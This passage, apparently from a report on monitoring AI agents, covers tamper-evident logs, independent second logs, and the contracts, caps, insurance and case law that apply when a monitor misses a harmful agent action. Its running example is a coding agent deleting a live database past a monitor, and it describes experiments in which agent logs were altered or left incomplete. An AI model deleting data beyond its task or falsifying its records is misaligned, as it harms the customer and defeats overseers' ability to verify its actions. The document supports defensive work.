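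Rowstron tested the AI auditor on 21 published codebases, asking among other things whether each matched the research paper that described it. These audits took between 20 and 85 minutes each. When Rowstron substituted the wrong paper for each codebase, the auditor found a mismatch every time. But 18 of its 63 answers to three questions that were more subjective also changed, although the code was the same. Rowstron used a computer that only imitated a trusted execution environment and a remote Google model, so the results are evidence about the auditor's judgment but not its confidentiality.

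*Attestable Audits* (2025) applies the same idea to safety benchmarks. A sealed computer runs the benchmarks, then publishes signed results. None of these projects measured how many dangerous agent actions a sealed monitor would miss.

### Checking that the log is complete

A sealed computer can check only the transcripts it receives. If the customer leaves out the billing session, the computer will correctly report that it found no deletion. *Auditor in a box* recommends that an outsider with broad access return regularly to confirm that the computer still receives the real logs and to look for activity elsewhere. Tamper-evident logs can do some of this checking between visits.

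The usual method is a hash chain. Each entry's fingerprint also covers the fingerprint before it:

$$h_i = \text{SHA-256}(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is the new entry, $h_{i-1}$ is the previous fingerprint, and SHA-256 is a standard way to compute fingerprints. Changing an old entry changes every later fingerprint. A Merkle tree instead combines fingerprints in pairs until one remains, so an outsider can check a single entry without seeing the rest. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design that needs only 3 kilobytes of proof for a log of 80 million events.

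Someone outside the company has to hold a fingerprint, or the company could rewrite the whole chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a public blockchain, which costs $2.30 per 100,000 events. A simpler option is for the customer to send the provider one fingerprint an hour. The fingerprint would reveal no readable content, and the customer could no longer secretly change or remove anything recorded before it.

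Entries added since the last fingerprint can still disappear. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) studied Oathpost, a service that approves or refuses agents' tool calls. When Shaw let the database confirm entries before saving them to disk, crashes erased seven decisions that the service had already sent out, and every chain still passed its check. Oathpost normally saves each decision before sending it, and in 70 runs with 13 kinds of fault, no decision that reached an agent was missing from the log.

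This protection also means that Oathpost can't approve anything if the database fails, so the customer must either stop its agents or let them act without approval. On Shaw's laptop, the service handled about 58 decisions a second for one customer. The log also contained decisions that arrived too late or not at all, so an entry doesn't prove that the action ran.

A more serious problem is that the program running the agent usually writes the log, and a hash chain protects a false entry as well as a true one. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made one such program omit or invent messages in 28 runs, and its chain passed the check every time. Even without tampering, SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, left some of the model's tool calls out of its records in 19 of 28 runs. None of the 16 agent frameworks in the study kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting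 the framework.

When Claude Sonnet 5 read the records, it flagged only 49% of those that Dai and colleagues had altered. They also kept a second log, written outside the agent program, which recorded the program's traffic with the model, the processes it started and the files it changed. By comparing the two logs mechanically, they found 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The model developer's stored copies of all 708 requests matched the second log exactly, so a developer that keeps such copies could provide a further check.

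*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) explains why the second log is necessary. Suppose a company claims that a person approved every email its agent sent. The agent's signed log lists three approved emails, but the agent may also have sent a fourth without approval and left it out, so nobody can confirm the claim from that log alone. A mail server outside the agent's control would show the fourth email. Confirming the claim requires an independent record of every email, although a single unapproved email is enough to disprove it.

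The database server's own log could serve as the independent record for the billing session. It would show the deletion even if the transcript didn't, provided the server stores the log where the agent can't delete it. The customer could compare this log with the transcript and send the provider only the mismatches. A full second log like the one Dai and colleagues used reveals more, because it contains the same code and passwords as the transcript. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second record keep only the fields needed to check the claim, which here might be the time, the database's name and the type of command.

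## Contracts and insurance for missed incidents

Suppose the database server's log proves that the agent deleted the billing database, and the monitor's record shows that the monitor gave the command too low a score to stop it. The software company loses $500,000 on repairs, lost sales and compensation to its clients. How much it can recover from the monitoring provider depends mainly on their contract. Apollo and White Circle both publish standard terms, and under either the company would probably recover only a small fraction of its loss.

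### What the providers promise

Apollo Research advertises a 93% catch rate for Watcher, but its terms guarantee no minimum level of performance. The customer also acknowledges that AI outputs vary in accuracy and don't replace human judgment, and that it should review them before relying on them. That review is hard to reconcile with blocking review, which customers buy so that nobody has to check most commands. If the advertised figure were false, a customer that relied on it might have a claim for misrepresentation, but one missed deletion wouldn't show that the figure was false.

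White Circle provides its service "as is" and doesn't guarantee that its results are accurate or complete. Customers agree to evaluate the results themselves, including by human review, and take sole responsibility for the policies they ask the monitor to apply. If the monitor missed the deletion because the customer's policy was vague, White Circle could argue that the customer was responsible.

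White Circle also forbids customers from using its service for benchmarking against competing products. Running two monitors on the same recorded sessions to see which misses more incidents is one of the few ways to compare them, but it could breach these terms, so a customer should get written permission first.

### Rights over the customer's data

Apollo Research uses de-identified data from customers' sessions, claims ownership of it, and may publish it. Apollo promises only "commercially reasonable efforts" to make sure the data doesn't identify the customer before publishing it. Its rights to the data continue after the contract ends.

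White Circle owns any "learnings or insights" it derives from customers' material and may train general models on de-identified data, which it defines as data that can't reasonably identify a person or the customer. A pricing formula from the billing module could meet that definition because it contains no names, so the definition protects the company's trade secret much less than it protects the client's email address.

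White Circle may also train models on its monitor's responses, which can include a summary of the reasons for a decision. The terms treat these responses as separate from the customer's material, even though a summary could quote the customer's code. A customer with valuable code should ask for a clause that gives these summaries the same protection as the transcript.

White Circle's *Data Processing Agreement* (2025) lets customers decide whether to send sensitive data, which Apollo bans, and applies White Circle's ordinary security measures to whatever they send. If a clinic sent patient records to Apollo that it had no right to share, and they leaked, the clinic might recover nothing.

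### Losses that the terms exclude

Both contracts exclude liability for several kinds of loss before any cap applies. Under Apollo's terms, neither party is liable for lost profits, lost business, damage to reputation, or "loss or corruption of data". White Circle excludes its own liability for lost data, lost revenue and business interruption. These exclusions cover most of the losses that result when an agent deletes a live database. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) uses the example of a coding agent that deletes a database to show how ordinary technology contracts exclude the harm that agents are most likely to cause.

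The company might still claim the wages of the engineers who rebuilt the database as a direct cost of the provider's failure. Apollo could reply that this cost also results from lost data.

Apollo Research also excludes liability for anything "caused or contributed to by" the customer's computing environment, including its software and systems. The agent and the database are both part of that environment, so a broad reading of the clause would cover almost every missed incident. A court might therefore look for a narrower reading that leaves the customer with some remedy.

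Apollo's liability also falls in proportion to the customer's share of the blame. A customer might be partly to blame if it left a database password in a file the agent could open. This reduction would rarely change what Apollo pays. If a court put 60% of the blame on the customer, a $500,000 claim would fall to $200,000, still far above the cap.

### What the caps leave

A liability cap is the most that one party can be made to pay the other. White Circle caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the six months before the incident, minus anything White Circle has already paid that customer for earlier claims. At an assumed price of $2,000 a month, the cap is $12,000 before any deduction.

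Apollo Research limits its total liability to 100% of the fees "paid or payable" and doesn't state a period, so the cap appears to grow as the contract continues. At the same assumed price, a customer would need to pay for 250 months, or nearly 21 years, before the cap reached $500,000. Apollo Research also offers Watcher for free, and read literally, the terms cap its liability to customers on the free plan at zero.

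| Contract, at an assumed $2,000 a month | Most the customer can recover | Share of a $500,000 loss |
|---|---|---|
| White Circle | $12,000 | 2.4% |
| Watcher, after six months | $12,000 | 2.4% |
| Watcher, after two years | $48,000 | 9.6% |
| Watcher, free plan | $0 | 0% |

The timing of payments could reduce White Circle's cap further. White Circle sells prepaid credits that last a year, so a customer that bought all its credits in January and had an incident in August might have paid nothing in the preceding six months.

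White Circle's cap and its exclusions for lost data and revenue don't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. A customer that could prove gross negligence could claim the whole $500,000, though courts require much more than an ordinary mistake. Apollo's terms make no exception for gross negligence, but they do for fraud, death or injury caused by negligence, and any other liability that the law doesn't allow Apollo to limit.

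Both caps also cover leaks of personal data. If someone stole the billing transcript from the provider's servers, the company's claim for the cost of warning its clients would count towards the same $12,000 as its claim for the deletion.

The customer's liability has no such limit. An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses, usually from claims by outsiders, and most of the indemnities here protect the provider. White Circle's customers must cover claims over material they had no right to share and claims about the policies they wrote. White Circle covers claims that its platform infringes intellectual property. Neither provider promises to cover a claim from a client whose records the agent deleted.

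### Who should bear the loss

A provider can defend a low liability cap by comparing its fee with the risk. Suppose a customer's agents attempt one deletion a year that would cost $500,000, and the monitor misses 7% of such actions. The expected loss from misses is $35,000 a year, but the customer pays only $24,000 a year for the service. A provider that accepted full liability would have to more than double its price. The customer would in effect be buying insurance from a software company, although an insurer could spread the risk over many more businesses.

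If a new version of the provider's scoring model misjudged one kind of command, many customers could also suffer losses in the same week. Customers, not the provider, choose the agent, decide what it can access and make the backups. If the provider paid every loss in full, customers would have less reason to do these things carefully.

The customer can reply that the provider controls how well the monitor detects danger. Apollo writes the instructions for scoring, tests the models and chooses the default settings. The customer can see only some of this work and can't easily measure the result. If a contract caps the provider's liability at $12,000, it gives the provider little financial reason to spend $100,000 fixing a known fault, although the provider may still do so to protect its reputation.

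Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) proposes that responsibility should follow control, so whoever has the right and practical ability to make a decision bears more of the risk from it. The article concerns companies that build and install agents, but the principle suits monitoring too. By that principle, the customer's argument is only partly right, because a customer can share control of detection. A customer of Apollo Research would do so by replacing the scoring models, raising the score at which Watcher blocks a command, or choosing a cheaper mode that caught 88% of high-severity failures instead of 93%.

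Under this principle, Apollo would bear more of the loss if its default settings failed because of a fault it knew about, and the customer would bear more if it had raised the threshold to save money. Many misses would fit neither case, such as when the model misjudges a command. As Mayer Brown notes about agents, neither side can yet estimate such risks well.

### How English law tests standard terms

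English law governs Apollo's terms and doesn't enforce every cap. Under the *Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977*, a business can limit its liability for negligence, or use its own standard terms to limit its liability for breaking a contract, only if the clause is reasonable. The provider must prove that the clause was reasonable, given what both sides knew or should have known when they made the contract. If the clause limits liability to a sum of money, the court must also consider what resources the provider could expect to have and whether it could have bought insurance.

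The closest precedent is *Goodlife Foods Limited v Hall Fire Protection Limited* (Lord Justice Coulson, 2018), which concerned a £7,490 fire protection system that Hall Fire had installed over a fryer in a frozen food factory. Ten years later there was a fire, and Goodlife alleged that a failed pipe joint had prevented the system from putting it out. Goodlife put its losses at about £6.6 million, some 880 times the contract price. Under its standard terms, Hall Fire excluded all liability for damage caused by its negligence, beyond replacing faulty parts, but could provide insurance for those risks at extra cost.

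The Court of Appeal upheld the clause. According to RPC's *Court of Appeal upholds wide exclusion clause*, the most notable factors were the two companies' equal bargaining power and the warning to take out insurance. Goodlife also had more than a year to read the terms and could have found a supplier whose terms were less strict. CMS Law-Now's *Court of Appeal supports robust approach to UCTA in construction* (2018) concludes that suppliers are well placed to defend such clauses when a defect causes obvious losses that their customers can insure against.

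A monitoring provider is in a similar position to Hall Fire. It charges a small fee to prevent a large loss, and the customer knows better than the provider what its database is worth. But Apollo's terms don't advise customers to insure, and a business can buy fire insurance much more easily than cover for an AI agent's mistakes. A court might also give less weight to the customer's freedom to choose another provider if most monitoring providers used similar caps.

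A 2026 High Court case is more encouraging for customers. A construction company in Dubai sued the law firm Kennedys Dubai for about £16 million, and the firm relied on a £3 million liability cap in its terms. Legal Futures' *Law firm's £3m liability cap "unreasonable", court rules* reports that the judge considered the cap unreasonable. The firm had at least £30 million of insurance, could have agreed to a higher cap at no cost, and gave no reason for the £3 million figure, which the two sides had not negotiated. A customer challenging Apollo's cap would therefore want to know how much insurance Apollo carried when they made the contract.

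The construction company still lost on this point. Solicitors Journal's *Convrgnt v Kennedys Dubai* explains that the judge held the Act didn't apply because the work was overwhelmingly connected to Dubai. The Act's test doesn't apply to a contract that falls under English law only because the parties chose it. This limit may matter less to Apollo's foreign customers, because Apollo is an English company and English courts usually apply the law of the service provider's home country if the parties make no choice. But Kennedys Dubai was registered in England too, so a foreign customer can't be sure of the Act's protection. White Circle's terms choose Delaware law, so its customers normally can't use the Act.

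Watcher's free plan is harder to assess. Its cap of zero may be less extreme than it looks, because the trial judge in the *Goodlife* case saw little practical difference between excluding liability entirely and limiting it to a small contract price. Apollo could also argue that no business expects a free service to cover its losses. The customer could reply that it provides data in return, because Apollo may use its sessions to improve the product.

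### Negotiated contracts

A large customer may negotiate its own terms instead of accepting the published ones. Any separate agreement that a customer has signed overrides White Circle's terms, and Apollo sells an enterprise version of Watcher. Those contracts are private, so the published terms show only where negotiations start. Clifford Chance expects customers that pay substantial sums to get better terms, while buyers of an off-the-shelf tool may have to accept the standard ones. It also expects suppliers to offer better terms as agents become common, as suppliers did when businesses first moved to online software.

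Reliable figures on the contract terms AI vendors agree to are scarce. One often repeated statistic, that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, comes from TermScout, a company that sells contract ratings. The statistic covers AI vendors in general, and a monitoring customer would also need to know how high the caps are.

A customer can also lose some legal protection by negotiating. Part of the reasonableness test applies only to standard terms. In a dispute over car dealers' software, a reseller claimed about $300 million from Pinewood UK. JD Supra's *Exclusion clauses grasping the nettle* reports that the test didn't apply to the exclusion clause because the parties had materially changed the standard terms, though not that clause. The separate rule on negligence also covers negotiated contracts, but a court is more likely to find a negotiated cap reasonable.

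The drinks company Trinsic challenged a cap in its contract with Procoll, then the world's only source of the collagen it used. According to Bristows' *The bespoke bargain bites back*, the court rejected the challenge because both sides had legal advice, Trinsic had real commercial leverage and they had negotiated the contract heavily. A customer that negotiates should therefore agree only to a cap it is prepared to be held to, because a court probably won't overturn it later.

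A monitoring contract could also require the monitor to flag at least 90 of 100 simulated dangerous actions each quarter. Mayer Brown recommends a similar statistical test for agents, using an agreed set of cases, because one successful run proves little. A monitor that catches 93% of dangerous actions on average would fail this test about 9% of the time by chance, so the contract should allow a retest. One that catches only 80% would pass less than 1% of the time. The customer and provider would have to keep the cases secret from whoever tunes the monitor, and replace them regularly.

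### What security companies offer

Managed security service providers use similar caps and exclusions, but over decades they have also developed other promises. Many agree to tell the customer about a serious threat within a fixed time, such as 30 minutes. If they miss the deadline, they usually credit the customer's next bill. A 5% credit on a $2,000 monthly fee is $100, so the promise works more as a measure of quality than as compensation.

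The provider's time limit also normally starts when it identifies the threat. The provider would break its promise if an analyst saw an alert about the billing database and took three hours to call, but not if the monitor never raised an alert, because the time limit wouldn't have started. For agent monitoring, a customer could ask for the limit to run from when the monitor receives the tool call.

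Larger customers often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches, called a super cap. It might be five times the annual fees, or $120,000 for a customer that pays $2,000 a month. But a super cap usually covers the provider's failure to protect data it holds. It would apply if someone stole the billing transcript from the provider, but probably not if the monitor failed to stop an agent from deleting the customer's database.

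Some security companies offer a warranty that pays after a successful attack. In 2016 SentinelOne introduced one that paid up to $1,000 for each machine affected by ransomware, with a maximum of $1 million. Sophos offers up to $1 million towards the cost of responding to an attack, also with a limit of $1,000 per machine. Customers don't have to prove that the security company was negligent, but they must meet conditions, which typically include installing the software on their machines, keeping it up to date, leaving the protective settings on and reporting the attack promptly.

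Such a warranty would do little for the billing company. The agent deleted one database on one server, so a warranty limited to $1,000 per machine would pay $1,000 towards a $500,000 loss. Also, these warranties cover attacks by outsiders, but the agent was doing a job the company had given it.

A provider could offer a better warranty for agents, one that might pay a fixed $50,000 whenever the monitor approves the deletion of a database on the customer's list of live systems. Both sides could check a claim against the list and the server's log without arguing about negligence. The provider could limit its risk by requiring customers to keep tested backups and use the provider's default thresholds. Neither Apollo nor White Circle offers anything like this in its published terms.

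### What insurance covers

A customer that accepts a low cap has to rely mostly on its own insurance. Cyber insurance commonly pays to restore data and replace income lost during an outage, but some of this cover applies only if someone has broken into the system. The agent in the billing session used a valid password and had permission to work on the billing code, so the company would need a policy that also covers accidental system failures or mistakes by its staff. It should ask the insurer in advance whether an agent's mistake counts. Policies also often exclude the first several hours of an outage.

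Claims from the company's clients come under a different kind of policy, professional liability insurance, which covers losses a business causes through poor work. A monitoring provider would rely on this insurance too if a customer sued it.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims from these policies. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that removes cover for claims connected with almost any use of AI. A monitoring provider with that exclusion would have very little cover, because its product and the agents it watches are both AI systems. In January 2026 the insurance data company Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Those policies mainly cover injuries and physical damage, so the change matters more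 to a company whose agents control machinery than to one that loses a database.

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian company Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected. Armilla gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A single wrong answer wouldn't be enough for a claim, so similar cover for a monitor might not pay out if the monitor missed one deletion.

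Another company, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, launched in 2025 with a plan to audit agents against its own standard and insure those that pass. Insurers that price policies this way will want evidence of how a customer's agents behave. A customer may then have to decide whether to also show its insurer transcripts containing the passwords and client details it tried to keep from the monitoring provider.

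An insurer that pays the billing company's $500,000 loss can usually take over the company's claim against the monitoring provider, which is called subrogation. Goodlife's insurers brought the fire protection case this way. But an insurer acquires only the rights its customer had, so a $12,000 cap in the monitoring contract would also apply to the insurer's claim.

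## Lawsuits against security monitors that missed incidents

Neither the billing company nor its insurer will find a close precedent for a claim over the deleted database. There seems to be no reported lawsuit against a monitoring provider for missing a harmful action by an AI agent. The nearest cases involve cybersecurity firms that missed intruders and alarm companies that mishandled fires or burglaries. Few have reached a verdict, and most of the published rulings decide only whether a claim may continue, not whether the allegations are true.

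### What a claimant must prove

In a contract claim, the customer must prove that it had a contract with the provider, that the provider broke it, and that the breach caused a loss. Breach is usually the hardest to prove. A provider that promised to stop every deletion of a live database would break that promise by missing one, but neither Apollo nor White Circle promises anything like that. English law implies a promise of reasonable care and skill into most contracts for services, unless the contract validly excludes it. To prove a breach of that promise, the customer must show that a competent provider would have done better, and even competent providers miss some dangerous actions.

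To win a negligence claim, the customer must show that the provider owed it a duty of care and breached that duty, and that the breach caused a foreseeable injury. *Affinity Gaming v. Trustwave Holdings Inc*, a 2016 order from the US District Court for the District of Nevada in a dispute between a casino company and a security firm, sets out these tests and the main obstacle to the claim, the economic loss rule. In many American states, this rule prevents a claimant from recovering financial losses in negligence unless there was also an injury or damage to property.

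The rule stops customers from using negligence law to escape the terms they agreed to. It also protects companies from claims by an unlimited number of strangers, since one outage can cost thousands of people money. The billing company's losses are financial, so the rule would probably bar a negligence claim unless a court treated the erased records as damaged property. American judges have disagreed in insurance cases about whether losing data counts as property damage. In 2000 a federal judge in Arizona treated the loss of a computer's programming as physical damage, while a federal appeals court held in 2003 that data isn't tangible property.

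Delaware and Nevada both make an exception for fraud claims, and Delaware makes another for claims over careless statements by a company whose business is supplying information. Many states also allow a negligence claim if the provider broke a duty that exists independently of the contract.

English law, which governs Apollo's terms, is more open to negligence claims for financial loss. In *Henderson v Merrett Syndicates* (1994), the House of Lords held that someone who takes on responsibility for a professional service can owe a duty in negligence as well as under a contract. But a customer gains little from this if the liability cap applies to both kinds of claim, as Apollo's does.

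### Claims about what the security company said

In October 2013, Affinity Gaming, which owned eleven casinos in four states, learned of fraudulent credit card activity on its systems and hired Trustwave to find the cause and help fix it. According to Affinity, Trustwave reported that it had contained the breach and that a backdoor, a hidden way into the system, was inert. Affinity then learned that its systems were still compromised and hired a second firm, which concluded that Trustwave had missed part of the breach and that none of Trustwave's recommendations would have kept the attacker out.

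The judge allowed the contract claim and several fraud claims to continue. Affinity alleged that Trustwave had lied about its abilities in order to win the work, and then about the investigation it had carried out. The judge also accepted that Trustwave's claim to specialist knowledge could have created a special relationship of trust between the companies.

The gross negligence claim failed as Affinity had written it. Delaware law, which the parties had chosen in their contract, required a duty separate from the contract, and Affinity hadn't alleged one. Under Nevada law, Affinity failed to allege that its injury was a foreseeable result of the breach. A negligent misrepresentation claim also failed. The judge gave Affinity 21 days to rewrite these claims and made no finding on whether Trustwave had done poor work or lied.

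A monitoring provider should therefore be careful about what it tells customers, when it sells the product and after an incident. If it assured the billing company, without checking, that no live data was affected, that statement could support a separate claim. Fraud is hard to prove, because the customer must show that the provider knew its statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. But Apollo's cap doesn't apply to fraud, so a customer that proved it could recover far more.

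One IT company has lost at trial on similar claims. Law360's *ACE American Insurance Company v. All Copy Products, Inc. et al* reports that a jury found All Copy liable for misrepresentations and for breaching its cybersecurity agreement with an investment firm. The judgment, over a 2021 email breach, was for nearly $4 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit, IT Services Firm Settle Cyber Breach Coverage Case* (2026). All Copy's insurer then argued that its policy didn't cover the judgment, and the parties settled that dispute in January 2026. Even if a customer wins in court, the provider's insurer may refuse to pay, and a small provider may not have the money itself.

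### Euronet and Heartland

Insurers have brought several of these cases through subrogation, after paying the customer's loss. One concerned Euronet Worldwide, which processes card payments. Euronet hired Trustwave to scan its systems, test their defences and check that it met the card industry's security standard. In December 2011, Euronet discovered that another supplier had failed to turn on encryption. Malware had entered the network, and thieves obtained about two million card numbers. JD Supra (2016) reports that Euronet paid about $6 million in damages. Its insurer, National Union, covered the damages and sued Trustwave in 2014.

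National Union argued that Trustwave had given an implied warranty that its work was accurate. In May 2016, a Delaware judge rejected this argument because the law recognised no such warranty here and the contracts disclaimed implied warranties anyway. Salvatore (2016) reported in *Trustwave Must Face Some Insurer Claims Over Data Breach* that other claims continued. The judge also ordered the parties to exchange evidence about which Trustwave company had done which work, and whether a 2006 or a 2011 contract applied. The 2006 contract sent disputes to Delaware, and the 2011 contract sent them to England and Wales.

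A year later, the two sides were still arguing about evidence, including how confidential two reports on the breach should remain, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *National Union Fire Insurance Company of Pittsburgh, PA v. Trustwave Holdings, Inc* (2017). A customer that sues its monitoring provider over a missed incident will face the same problem, because it may have to give the provider's lawyers transcripts and investigation reports it has kept private. The case was still active in December 2017, and no final ruling on Trustwave's responsibility seems to have been reported.

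A larger dispute arose from the theft of more than 88 million card numbers from Heartland Payment Systems, another card processor. Heartland's insurers paid $30 million and sought to recover it from Trustwave, which had scanned Heartland's systems every month and certified that they met the card industry's standard. In December 2007, a hacker entered through Payroll Manager, a program on Heartland's office network, and by May 2008 malware had reached the separate payment network.

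Trustwave had not scanned Payroll Manager because the office network was supposed to be cut off from the payment network. The insurers' expert said Trustwave should have discovered the connections between the two networks and scanned both. Trustwave relied on the industry's rules, which make the merchant responsible for deciding what to scan. It also argued that a scan might not have found the flaw, and that Heartland had detected the attack within two days but failed to remove all the malware. Heartland had apparently told Trustwave only that it had found a weakness, not that someone had already used it.

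In March 2024, a Delaware judge held that most of these questions would have to go to trial. Most of the insurers' claims, including those for breach of contract and gross negligence, had already failed because the insurers brought them too late. Only claims under promises to cover Heartland's losses remained. Trustwave had also discarded its working papers before the insurers demanded payment in 2018.

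Similar arguments could arise over the billing session. Watcher doesn't check every Codex call, so Apollo could argue that it wasn't responsible for a deletion Watcher never checked. The company would need its transcripts, settings and alerts to show what Watcher had covered. Deleting records after seven days protects clients' details, but it could destroy the evidence before anyone notices the loss. A customer could keep tamper-evident logs for longer and preserve the full transcript of any session that ends in an incident.

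### Ace American and the CoWorx ransomware attack

The most recent case of this kind followed a 2024 ransomware attack on CoWorx Staffing Services. CoWorx's insurer, Ace American, part of the Chubb group, paid more than $500,000 under a cyber policy and sued two suppliers, Congruity 360 and Trustwave, in a New Jersey federal court on 15 September 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Chubb Unit Sues Data, Cyber Firms Over Ransomware Costs* (2025) reports that Congruity supplied the virtual machines on which CoWorx ran its web applications. Ace alleges that the contract clearly required multi-factor authentication, in which users give a second proof of identity besides a password, and that Congruity never set it up.

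That allegation is fairly easy to test, because the authentication was either in place or it wasn't. Ace also alleges more generally that the two companies failed to prevent or mitigate the attack. Such a claim against the security company usually depends on what its contract required it to watch, how serious it judged any warning to be, and when it told the customer. If it saw the attack and called CoWorx promptly, it may have done all it promised. If it rated a serious warning low, Ace would still have to show that a competent analyst would have rated the warning higher and that an earlier call would have saved money.

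Each supplier can also blame the other. Trustwave could argue that attackers got in because Congruity left out a basic protection, while Congruity could argue that a competent monitor should have caught them anyway. If both are right, a court would have to decide how much of the loss each supplier caused.

Law360's *ACE American Insurance Company v. Congruity 360, LLC et al* (2025) lists the case as a contract dispute before Judge Susan D. Wigenton. No ruling or settlement seems to have been reported, so Ace's claims remain allegations. National Law Review describes the case as part of a trend in which insurers look for contract breaches by their policyholders' security suppliers. An insurer's decision to sue could therefore draw a customer into a dispute with a provider it still relies on.

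### Claims with and without a direct contract

An insurer's chances in court often depend on whether its customer had a contract with the company at fault. Carrier Management (2026) compares two recent appeal rulings that had different outcomes.

In the first case, the customers did have contracts with Blackbaud, which supplied software to charities and schools and stored information about their donors. An attacker entered Blackbaud's systems in February 2020, and the company didn't notice until May. In July it told customers that the attacker had accessed no personal information about their donors, so they didn't need to do anything. Within days it learned that this was wrong, but it didn't publicly disclose the full extent of the theft until late September. The customers paid for their own investigations, legal advice and notices to donors, and their insurers sought to recover the cost.

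In February, the Delaware Supreme Court revived insurers' lawsuit against Blackbaud in *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc.* (2026), after a trial judge had dismissed it. Blackbaud had promised to use commercially reasonable security. The insurers alleged that it kept unencrypted data on old servers, didn't install security updates and ignored an employee's warnings. The court ruled that the insurers did not have to describe each client's losses separately at the outset, because all the clients had the same contract and similar expenses. It added that whether a breach caused a loss is ordinarily a question for trial. The insurers had dropped their negligence claims by then, and no court has yet decided whether Blackbaud broke its contracts.

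Blackbaud also had a liability cap, which limited each client's recovery to $25,000 or six months' fees, whichever was greater, according to the Delaware Superior Court's *Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America v. Blackbaud, Inc* (2025). Travelers had paid about $1.56 million for 78 clients, or roughly $20,000 each. A cap of this size could leave many of those claims intact, but it would cut a single $500,000 claim by 95% if six months' fees were no more than $25,000. Caps therefore protect a provider less when one failure causes modest losses for many customers.

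If someone stole the transcripts a monitoring provider hosted, the provider would be in Blackbaud's position, because it would have failed to protect data in its own care. When a monitor fails to catch an agent deleting data, the loss happens on the customer's systems, and most security promises in the provider's contract don't cover losses there.

In the second case, the injured company used the breached company's technology through a supplier. Zoll, which sells medical devices, bought email services from Fusion, and Fusion used archiving technology from Barracuda. In 2018, a breach at Barracuda exposed information about Zoll's patients, who sued Zoll and reached a settlement. Fusion's insurer, Axis, acquired Zoll's and Fusion's claims and pursued them against Barracuda. Axis lost on both companies' claims in the First Circuit's *Axis Insurance Company v. Barracuda Networks, Inc* (2025).

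Zoll had no contract with Barracuda, so Axis argued that fairness required Barracuda to repay the settlement. The court held that Massachusetts law allows such a claim only when one party is legally responsible for another's wrongdoing, as an employer is for an employee. The judges described Barracuda as "an independent contractor's independent contractor", too distant from Zoll for the claim to succeed.

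Fusion's contract with Barracuda required Fusion to include clauses limiting liability in its contracts with customers, but Fusion left them out of its contract with Zoll. Axis argued that Barracuda had waived this condition by never checking Fusion's contracts, though it had the right to. The court disagreed because Barracuda had no duty to check and its contract with Fusion stated that delay in using a right did not waive it.

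A customer of hosted Watcher is in a similar position to Zoll when one of the AI companies that score its sessions makes a mistake. Apollo has the contract with that company, so the customer would normally have to claim against Apollo. A self-hosting customer has its own contracts with the AI companies and can rely on those, though the terms may limit liability just as tightly. A business that resells monitoring should also check which clauses its supplier requires it to put in customers' contracts, because it could lose the right to sue if one is missing.

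### Outsiders who lose money

People who aren't party to the monitoring contract usually have a weaker claim. After hackers stole about 40 million card numbers from the retailer Target in 2013, two banks, Trustmark and Green Bank, sued Target and the security company Trustwave. The banks, which had to replace their customers' cards, alleged that Trustwave had failed to find weaknesses in Target's systems and to detect the intrusion. Trustwave's chief executive replied that the company did not monitor Target's network. Both banks dropped the suit within about a week of filing it in March 2014, so no court ruled on their allegations. The case is weak evidence about when a monitor is liable, because Trustwave may not have been Target's monitor.

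Bloomberg Businessweek reported in March 2014 that security software from FireEye had raised alerts before most of the data left Target's network, but Target's staff had not acted on them. They had also turned off a feature that could have deleted the malware automatically. Other banks sued Target, and in 2015 it agreed to pay about $39 million to settle their claims. If the billing company ignored an alert or switched off blocking, its clients would have a stronger case against it, and its own case against the provider would be weaker.

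The economic loss rule doesn't always protect the company at fault from claims by outsiders. In 2013, a federal appeals court let several banks continue a negligence claim against Heartland, partly because Heartland could foresee exactly which banks a breach would harm and the banks might otherwise have had no remedy. A traveller at a car rental desk during PocketOS's outage would find it harder to make that argument against a monitoring provider, because the provider could not have known who would be travelling that weekend.

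### Alarm companies and gross negligence

Alarm companies have sold monitoring under low liability caps for much longer than cybersecurity firms have, and New York's highest court has considered their contracts several times. It won't enforce a clause that exempts a company from liability for gross negligence or limits that liability to a nominal sum. The court defines gross negligence as conduct that shows "reckless disregard for the rights of others" or comes close to intentional wrongdoing.

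*Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992) arose from a fire in a Manhattan skyscraper whose fire alarm was monitored by Holmes Protection. After a confused phone call about whether the alarm was in service, a Holmes dispatcher ignored signals from the building and didn't report them to the fire department. The court held that a jury should decide whether this was an ordinary mistake or gross negligence. It also let the owner sue in negligence, because a fire alarm company serves a public interest in safety and because the loss was sudden and catastrophic. Plaintiffs could make a similar argument against a company that monitors agents in a hospital or a power station, but probably not against one that protects billing records.

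In *Abacus Federal Savings Bank v. ADT* (2012), burglars broke into a bank's vault and emptied safe deposit boxes. The bank alleged that its two alarm contractors, ADT and Diebold, had known for weeks or months that the equipment was malfunctioning but didn't investigate or tell the bank. The court held that these allegations, if true, could amount to gross negligence. It rejected the separate negligence claims because the companies' duties came from their contracts, but it allowed the contract claim against Diebold to continue despite the clause limiting Diebold's liability.

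The claim against ADT failed for another reason. The bank had agreed in its contract to insure itself and to waive its insurer's right to recover from ADT. The court enforced this waiver of subrogation even though it had accepted the allegations of gross negligence, because the clause required the bank to rely on insurance rather than go uncompensated. Such a waiver can therefore protect a provider more than a low cap on liability. Before signing one, a customer should check that its policy covers an AI agent's mistakes and that its insurer permits the waiver.

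An ordinary error rarely amounts to gross negligence. In *Colnaghi v. Jewelers Protection Services* (1993), thieves entered an art gallery through a skylight that the alarm company hadn't wired, and the same court held that this wasn't gross negligence. In 1998, a lower New York court held that a late or inadequate response to an alarm isn't gross negligence on its own either. In *Abacus*, by contrast, the companies allegedly knew about a fault and did nothing about it.

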